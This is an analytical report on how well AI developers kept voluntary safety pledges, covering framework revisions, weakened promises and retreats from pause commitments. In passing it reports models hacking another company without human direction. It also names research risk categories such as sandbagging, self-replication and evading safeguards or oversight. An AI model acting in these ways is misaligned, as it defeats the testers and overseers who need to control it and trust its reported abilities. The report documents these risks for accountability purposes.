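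A third assessment from that summer was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He gave the example of reward schemes for outsiders who report weaknesses. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had one, but none paid for jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The White House commitments include rewards for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", so the schemes excluded much of what they were meant to cover.

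Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with the models themselves, but Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for including them. A later extension of the scheme can't explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues cite a document from 2023, before Stein-Perlman complained. The two sides may mean different things by a problem with a model. Either way, OpenAI's score, one of the highest in the study, includes credit that Stein-Perlman would have refused.

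### The Seoul signatories in mid-2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the White House scoring with newer evidence, so those results describe 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only four of the sixteen companies and grades their safety work as a whole. But it records what the Seoul signatories among its nine companies had done about the frameworks they promised.

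Five of the seven companies that had signed had a framework. The Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as having published a framework and partially implemented it. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, meaning that most of the policies and safeguards in the document are in operation. Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own answer to a survey, which nobody outside the company has verified.

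Meta's entry is the more surprising one, because the Institute's expert panel gave its framework a C-, below OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C. A company can finish implementing a modest framework sooner than a demanding one, so a list that records only progress can make the company that promised less look better. Outsiders may not be able to check even the progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the commitments in twelve frameworks too vague to determine whether companies had kept them.

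The 2026 evidence also casts doubt on the full marks OpenAI had for sharing information in 2024, which it got partly because it had agreed to give a US government institute access to its models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. (California law now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.) The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information with one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, but it didn't disclose which companies had shared information or what they had shared.

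### Promises that companies missed or disputed

Averages are a poor guide to whether a company broke its word in a particular case. To judge that, we need to look at the wording of the promise, what the company did and any response it gave.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is unusually easy to check because it required a public document by a set date, 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded all sixteen original signatories against that deadline. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises*, none got better than a B- and six got an F. Most had not done everything they promised, including Meta, Mistral and xAI.

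xAI had only a draft ready. It announced that a finished version would follow within three months, missed that date too, and published one in August 2025. Even then it had arguably not delivered what it signed. The Seoul text asks for an explicit process to follow when a model crosses a threshold, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that nothing in xAI's procedures connected crossing a threshold to the decision whether to release.

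*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that only three of the eight signatories that had not published a framework came from China.

**OpenAI's computing power.** In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it then had to a new safety team over four years. Unnamed sources told Fortune that the team never received it. According to Quartz's summary of the reports, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips that train and run models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

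OpenAI could partly defend itself. The term doesn't end until July 2027, and other teams' work may count. The promise also covered only a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power, which becomes a smaller share of the total each time it buys more chips. OpenAI might still reach the figure, or might already have passed it, and outsiders couldn't tell. But refusing chips to the team it had created for the purpose, and then closing that team, is hard to reconcile with the promise. If the unnamed sources are right, this is a fairly clear case of decoupling. Tech Brew reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but he gave no percentage.

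**Tests for self-replication.** Under the White House commitments, red-teaming must give significant attention to a list of risks, including a model's ability to copy itself. Stein-Perlman found no sign in 2024 that Microsoft or Meta tested for this. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for self-replication specifically, but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. Those tests are relevant, since a model unable to break into computers would struggle to spread across them, but the companies had agreed to give attention to self-replication itself. By the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of testing for every risk on the list.

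OpenAI had also promised the White House to test new models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the spring of 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressed to rush those tests on GPT-4o to meet a launch date, according to three unnamed people in a report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The tests took a week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." The pledge sets no minimum length or thoroughness for testing, so OpenAI could rush the tests and still keep the promise as written. Rushed testing can't be detected by asking only whether a company red-teams its models. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming that year, although for a later model.

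Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the model card, which contains such a report, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. The White House text sets no deadline for reports, so this was more a delay than a broken promise. But by Google's reasoning, a company could put off reporting on a model the public is already using for as long as it calls the model experimental.

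**Grok's instructions.** In 2025, unauthorised changes to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to censor political content and, in a separate incident, to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the instructions and promising to keep them up to date. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that xAI had not updated them since December. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2024 and has kept it better. It has published the instructions for thirteen models and logs the changes, but leaves out the part that describes the tools a model can use.

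The most serious dispute concerns OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of its framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company without human direction. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several specialists think those models may already have reached that level. OpenAI did not report its two-week pause in some training until August. Whether it broke its promise in July depends on whether the models had reached that level by then, and OpenAI's own leaders make that judgment.

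## Do the commitments weaken over time?

Showing that a commitment has weakened requires measuring the same promise in the same way at two dates, which very few researchers have done. The scoring of the White House commitments covers only one date. Two rankings of AI companies come out roughly every year, but their makers have changed the questions, the companies or the way they collect evidence between editions. Safety frameworks are easier to compare because anyone can read two versions side by side.

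Two studies have examined how companies revised their commitments. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI compared the wording of two companies' revisions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed individual promises through twelve revisions by seven companies. The other five companies with frameworks (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had not issued a new version by September 2026. Their written promises therefore remain unchanged, although the companies wrote them for much weaker models than today's.

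### How much the frameworks promised

How far a company can weaken its commitments depends on how much it promised. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who is in charge. Definite wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

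Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

The low scores partly reflect a benchmark that the researchers deliberately set above current practice in a young industry. They scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. (SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.) The 54% is more informative, because some company had already put each of those practices in writing. It may still overstate what the leading developers could easily promise. A company that is years away from a dangerous model can promise a lot without having to do much, and on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models.

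These scores describe one moment, but xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could list what had changed.

### xAI's revisions

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in the final August version, which says only that xAI "may also provide" outside red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of what it publishes. That would give them more to read, but it doesn't commit xAI to having them test the safeguards.

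Other changes involved only a word or two. xAI had written in the draft that it would notify law enforcement "immediately", but changed this to "we may notify" in the final version. Stelling and colleagues found that "would" had become "may" throughout the passages on sharing information. In February, outside red teams only had to be "qualified", but by August they had to be "vetted and qualified", which allowed xAI to turn more of them away.

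xAI could reply that the February text was a draft, and that people publish drafts in order to change them. That is a fair point about any single word. It is a weaker defence of the changes as a whole, because xAI published no explanation of them. The timing doesn't help either. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August the thresholds were missing from the final version.

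SaferAI's comparison lists only the changes that weakened the text. Zhu counted changes in both directions and found that xAI weakened or removed 17 of the draft's 42 promises, strengthened 10 and added 7. A small revision in December 2025 mostly strengthened the text. The next one, in June 2026, weakened 24 promises and strengthened 10. Until then, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a low bar, but anyone with the test results could check whether a model met it. The new version sets no numerical limit. Instead, xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable, with some margin of safety.

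### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0 in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues identified five kinds of weakening:

- **Monitoring after release.** Version 2.0 listed the evidence that monitoring would draw on, such as attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 refers to "post-market monitoring" and leaves out the list.
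- **Safety cases.** A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. In version 2.0 it "will be updated" as testers and analysts learn more. In version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- **Thresholds.** One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed it if progress was substantially faster than "2020–2024 rates", with a doubling as the example. In version 3.0 the comparison is with "historical rates". Two separate hacking thresholds with numerical benchmarks became one without them.
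- **Comparison with competitors.** Version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose when it decides whether to release. Version 2.0 had no such provision.
- **Who decides.** Three named councils became an "appropriate governance function".

The change from "2020–2024 rates" to "historical rates" may matter more than the loss of the example. The 2020–2024 baseline was fixed, but "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI had already begun to speed up research. Each year of fast progress would then raise the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

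Google DeepMind could have defended several of these edits, since nobody has a good way to measure whether AI research is going twice as fast as it did in 2022, and a list of evidence can go out of date. Instead, according to Zhu, its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu found that the revision weakened 17 promises, and the announcement did not clearly disclose any of these changes.

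Version 3.1, from April 2026, reversed the direction of the earlier changes. Google DeepMind strengthened ten promises, added eleven and weakened six.

### OpenAI's rewrite, and the one it has announced

OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Apart from changes to what it said about pausing, the largest visible change was to the risk levels. The beta rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the new version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the new version, concedes that the lower levels made little practical difference, since every decent model was already at least Medium and everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released. But it argues that the full scale had helped people think about how close a model was to danger.

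OpenAI also sorted risks into two groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement became "Tracked Categories", which have thresholds and safeguards. Risks it understood less well became "Research Categories", for which it was still developing tests. These include a model copying itself, hiding its abilities from testers (sandbagging) or getting round its safeguards.

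Some promises disappeared with less notice. In the beta, OpenAI had committed to a dedicated programme for finding new kinds of risk, because its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The new version dropped the programme, which Stelling and colleagues treat as a loss for the whole industry because by 2025 none of the twelve companies scored above 10% for promising to look for unknown risks. OpenAI had also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but the new version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the rewrite, but according to Zhu the list omits this one.

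The rewrite also made some things clearer. OpenAI listed five conditions a risk must meet before the company tracks it, and described the kinds of safeguards it would use against misuse, theft and models acting against their developers' wishes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical commentary, calls the safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

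o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under the revised framework. OpenAI's internal safety group found that neither reached High in any tracked category, so the company didn't need a looser rule on safeguards to release them. This is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI rewrote the framework to release a particular model.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a further rewrite of its 2025 framework, but it acted on the existing text in the meantime. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it used that text to rate a model Critical for the first time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) were beginning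 to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its controls from research through to release. These two documents describe stricter practice than the 2025 text requires, though neither is the promised new framework.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has the same people to carry out the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

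### Counting the changes

Examples can mislead, because a critic looking for weaker wording will find some. Zhu reduced this problem by listing every promise in the earlier version of a framework and looking for its counterpart in the later one. A change counted if it affected what a promise covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a test result. So replacing "will" with "may" counted as weakening, but renumbering a section did not count as a change. The table also counts promises as "weakened" if a company removed them or moved them to another document.

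| Revision | Earlier promises | Weakened | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
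| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

When companies changed an existing promise, they weakened it 75% of the time. This is the best evidence that frameworks weaken over time, and it doesn't depend on any one company. Without Anthropic, whose revisions include its much-discussed retreat on pausing, the figure is still 67%.

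However, the 75% excludes promises that did not change and promises that were newly added. If we count a company's promises afresh at each revision, about 43% stayed the same, another 43% got weaker and 14% got stronger. The companies also added 173 new promises, and if we include those, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes. We can't tell from a count whether a new promise to write a report makes up for a lost promise to let outsiders run tests.

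The coding is also questionable. If a change made a promise stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share of changes that weakened a promise to 70%. A version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty changes and found weakening in 77% and 78% of them, compared with Zhu's 85%. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the finding that most changes weakened promises seems fairly secure.

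### Military use

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military use of their models, but gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral in seeking work with armed forces. Anthropic has kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

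This is a clear retreat from what the four companies had said. Whether it is a retreat on safety depends on one's view of military work. A company could argue that a ban leaves its country's defence to less careful suppliers, and a critic could answer that no use of AI is more dangerous. The joint pledges don't settle this question, since neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text bans military use. Scale AI therefore didn't contradict itself when it released a language model for military users in November 2024 and said about a week later that it intended to keep its White House commitments.

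### A new president

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to Joe Biden, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only three gave anything close to a yes. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to "follow through", and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

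Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to two posts in which Sam Altman congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI. Amazon talked about working with policymakers, Salesforce about creating guardrails, and IBM about avoiding burdensome regulation. None of the companies that answered took back a promise, but they also said nothing that anyone could hold them to.

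The pledge was to last until regulation replaced it, so a change of president did not release the signatories. It is unclear why so few were willing to repeat their promises. They may have been preparing to drop the commitments, or they may not have wanted to praise Biden's policy to his successor, who had just promised to undo it. Their statements were also a poor guide to their conduct, since OpenAI and Anthropic scored far higher for conduct than Inflection and Scale AI.

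Experts whom FedScoop interviewed disagreed about what would happen next. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected companies to give safety less priority once the federal government stopped pressing them. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the pledge covered. Without a second round of scoring, we can't say who was right.

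### Have the companies' grades fallen?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, in late 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, four received lower grades in the second. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+, and the grades for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not change.

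These grades are a poor measure of whether promises weakened. The latest edition covers nine companies, up from six in the first, and uses 37 indicators, up from 33 in an earlier edition. Reviewers also decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so a company's grade can change because a reviewer changes their mind or a different reviewer grades it. Such changes could easily lower a grade from C+ to C.

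The grades also reflect events, so a company can keep all its promises and still lose marks for harm its product causes. The institute said that scores for current harms had dropped considerably in the December 2025 edition, largely because of "horrific incidents" involving ChatGPT (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

Another objection is that the institute may not be impartial. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and a finding that voluntary promises are failing helps that campaign. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release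 their model weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

This is a good reason to distrust the level of the grades, but less of a reason to distrust a change in them, since a panel that is equally harsh every year would mark companies down by about the same amount each time. The institute also reported that Meta had improved. Its most specific charge is that four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, and anyone can read the published texts of those pledges.

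Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including the training data, computing power and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in the index's method.

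In 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using information that was already public. The following year they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so most of the 21-point rise in scores came from asking for reports. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. Several companies did not submit a report, and the researchers collected the information themselves for six of the thirteen.

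Comparing the same companies across years removes one of these problems. Amazon lost 2 points between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The small losses could easily come from the new indicators. Meta's and Mistral's are too large to dismiss that way, although Mistral was one of the companies that sent no report. The firmest evidence comes from the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues note that it stopped disclosing them even though it was one of the highest scorers.

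When companies disclose less, their safety commitments become harder to check. Disclosing less does not always break a commitment, because many of these companies never promised to share that information.

### Where the frameworks grew

Some companies promise more than they used to. Zhu counted 57 new promises in Meta's 2026 framework, more than the earlier version contained in total. They include provisions on losing control of a model. The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks and how they could lead to harm.

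Google DeepMind's commitments now also cover models that manipulate people, models whose goals differ from their developers' and models that only its own staff use. The last addition closes a gap, since a model can do damage inside a company long before the public gets access to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, also covers some internal use, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

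The institute concluded that these fuller frameworks have "weak teeth" and found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A framework can therefore cover more risks while its commitments weaken. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added new risks to its framework but made its promises about the old ones vaguer.

Some weaker wording may also correct a mistake. The first frameworks were guesses about how to manage models that nobody had built. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. In 2026 it replaced this with assessments before and after launch that depend on what a system is for and whom it affects. Zhu counts the change as a weakening because it removed the fixed schedule. But a sixfold increase in performance is a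 poor measure of danger, and a system that screens loan applications may need more attention than a much more capable one that writes advertisements.

The law gives companies another reason to soften their language. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes "may" a safer word than "will". But this doesn't seem to be the main cause, because weakening became slightly less common after the law took effect in January 2026. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes to existing promises were weakenings before that date, compared with 72% after. Companies may have started to prepare for the law early, but even before California passed it, most of the changes Anthropic and OpenAI made to their promises were weakenings.

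### Telling learning from retreat

If companies were only correcting honest mistakes, we might expect them to find about as many promises that were too lax as too strict. They mostly found ones that were too strict. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a retreat, because people who write rules before trying to follow them may well ask too much of themselves. To judge a particular revision, it helps to ask whether the company gave a reason, listed the change, was close to a launch, and replaced what it removed with something equivalent.

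**A published reason** is the easiest of these to supply, so it is the weakest evidence. It still helps because other researchers can check a claim such as "We found that this test doesn't predict danger," whereas they can't check a statement that a threshold has been "sharpened."

A change log is useful only if it is specific. Microsoft wrote in its log that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, and it changed this to every twelve. Zhu found that for 64% of all changes, the company's own account either left out the change or didn't make clear whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference nearly disappears if any mention of the general topic counts as disclosure. Companies tended to say that something had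 changed, but they were less likely to say which way when the promise got weaker.

The clearest way to disclose changes is to publish a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven later revisions, but not for the largest. Meta, by contrast, replaced its framework in March 2025 with an altered file that carried the same version number. The earlier file covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and the new one covered only those that exceed them.

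The timing of a revision is often weak evidence of a company's motive, because the leading companies now release models so often that almost any revision falls near a launch. It is stronger evidence when the old rule would have affected a particular model, as the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft would have affected Grok 4.

**An equivalent replacement** is the hardest to fake, because readers can compare the old and new texts without trusting the company's account of its motives. A replacement is equivalent if it would catch the same problem. Naver's assessments before launch would probably do so, at least for products it releases. xAI's option to show outsiders an unredacted report would not catch a safeguard that fails under attack. The replacement can be in another document if it is just as specific. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its main policy a plan for security audits that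 included independent testing by renowned experts. The nearest equivalent, in its separate compliance document, says that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

xAI's removal of its thresholds does badly on all four questions, and Naver's revision does fairly well on those that the evidence can answer. OpenAI's promise of access for outside researchers and governments is harder to place. The company dropped it in April 2025 without listing the change, and put a discretionary clause in its place. By the test, that was a retreat. Nineteen months later, OpenAI let four outside organisations begin work inside the company, which goes further than the promise it had dropped.

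## What became of the promises to pause?

A pause pledge can be the most expensive part of a company's safety framework, because keeping it may mean holding back a valuable model while rivals sell theirs. Anthropic made the best-known pause pledge in September 2023 and loosened the terms around it in 2024 and 2025. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, before its models reached the levels at which the company doubted it could comply.

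### The pledge of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to get through. It could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

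Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the next level. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to raise an alarm while the model was still some way below the dangerous level.

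Anthropic promised to pause training if tests suggested that a model was close to the next level before the safeguards were ready. It would then check whether the warning was false. If it was, the company would write better tests, publish the change and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards against theft were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

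In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out treating its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models were dangerous too. It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

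But Anthropic's board could always approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. The company then had to publish the new text before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental.

### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

A year later, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, but the surrounding terms had changed.

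The biggest change was to the competitor clause, which had previously required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, point out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic’s thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation, but it could go ahead with the lower safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many people went on treating the pledge as unconditional.

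Anthropic also doubled the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, and dropped a fixed safety margin that it couldn't reliably measure. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of the first year found that the latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the risk had been minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. The missing techniques matter more than the three-day delay, because a company that underestimates its model's abilities won't know that it should pause.

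In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise, to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It said dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, but ASL-4 was still largely undefined. A pledge to pause does little at such a level, because nobody can tell whether the company has met the standard.

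That same month, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Among the attackers it covered, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now also excluded anyone a state had compromised, and any employee who had standing access to the systems that handle model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that people seeking a weapon are more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal one. Both points seem right, but a single employee could be enough to take the weights, and the standard now excludes the employees best placed to do so.

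Anthropic had promised to pause training of more capable models if its security fell short of the ASL-3 standard. It narrowed that standard with a short edit in the same month it first had to meet it. This made a pause less likely, though the wording of the pledge stayed the same. The published texts don't show whether the company could have met the wider standard.

By then a pause was also well down the list of responses. If safeguards were late, Anthropic's executives could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. But the 2025 text did require Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it.

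### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. By Zhu's count, it weakened or removed 56 of the 69 promises in the previous version. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises on its own account to keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, but it now lists security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves as a recommendation to the industry.

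Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, but it still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

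Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Nor does either cover a model that could help with weapons but falls short of "highly capable". Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't maintain even the protections it still promises unconditionally.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the default is very important. The 2024 text required evidence that a rival was careless before the company could relax its safeguards, while version 3.0 requires evidence about all its rivals before the company must delay. If Anthropic had a dangerous model, lacked the safeguards, and couldn't tell what its competitors were doing, it would have had to wait under the old text but could go ahead under the new one.

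### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to tell the public more. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behaviour of its models. These are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of the goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. Later grades will be more informative, because launching a research project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce.

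Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. AI companies already publish system cards, which each describe a single model and its test results. A Risk Report covers all of the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. As Williams and Freund describe it, the old competitor clause required Anthropic to lobby the government but not to give this kind of public account.

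Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, with limited outside review. It must bring in an independent reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees an almost complete text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticisms. None of Anthropic's models met these conditions in February 2026, although the company was already running trial reviews. Outsiders also check each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

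Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4, from July 2026, is the latest that METR lists. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations its promises don't cover. It said it had always been free to do this, which is correct, so the sentence adds no obligation. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. This strengthens the policy, because the company's executives can no longer avoid a review just by redacting less.

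Other revisions changed the thresholds. In May Anthropic redefined the more serious of its two weapons thresholds. The old definition covered models that significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. The new one covers models that can replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons about as destructive as Covid-19 or worse. A model now has to do more to reach the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive, so it's hard to say whether the threshold went up or down.

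The definition of "highly capable" changed in April and again in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic says the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. This makes sense if the aim is to catch runaway acceleration. But the same definition determines when Anthropic must delay and when it must call in a reviewer, so a model could do much of a laboratory's research without triggering either requirement.

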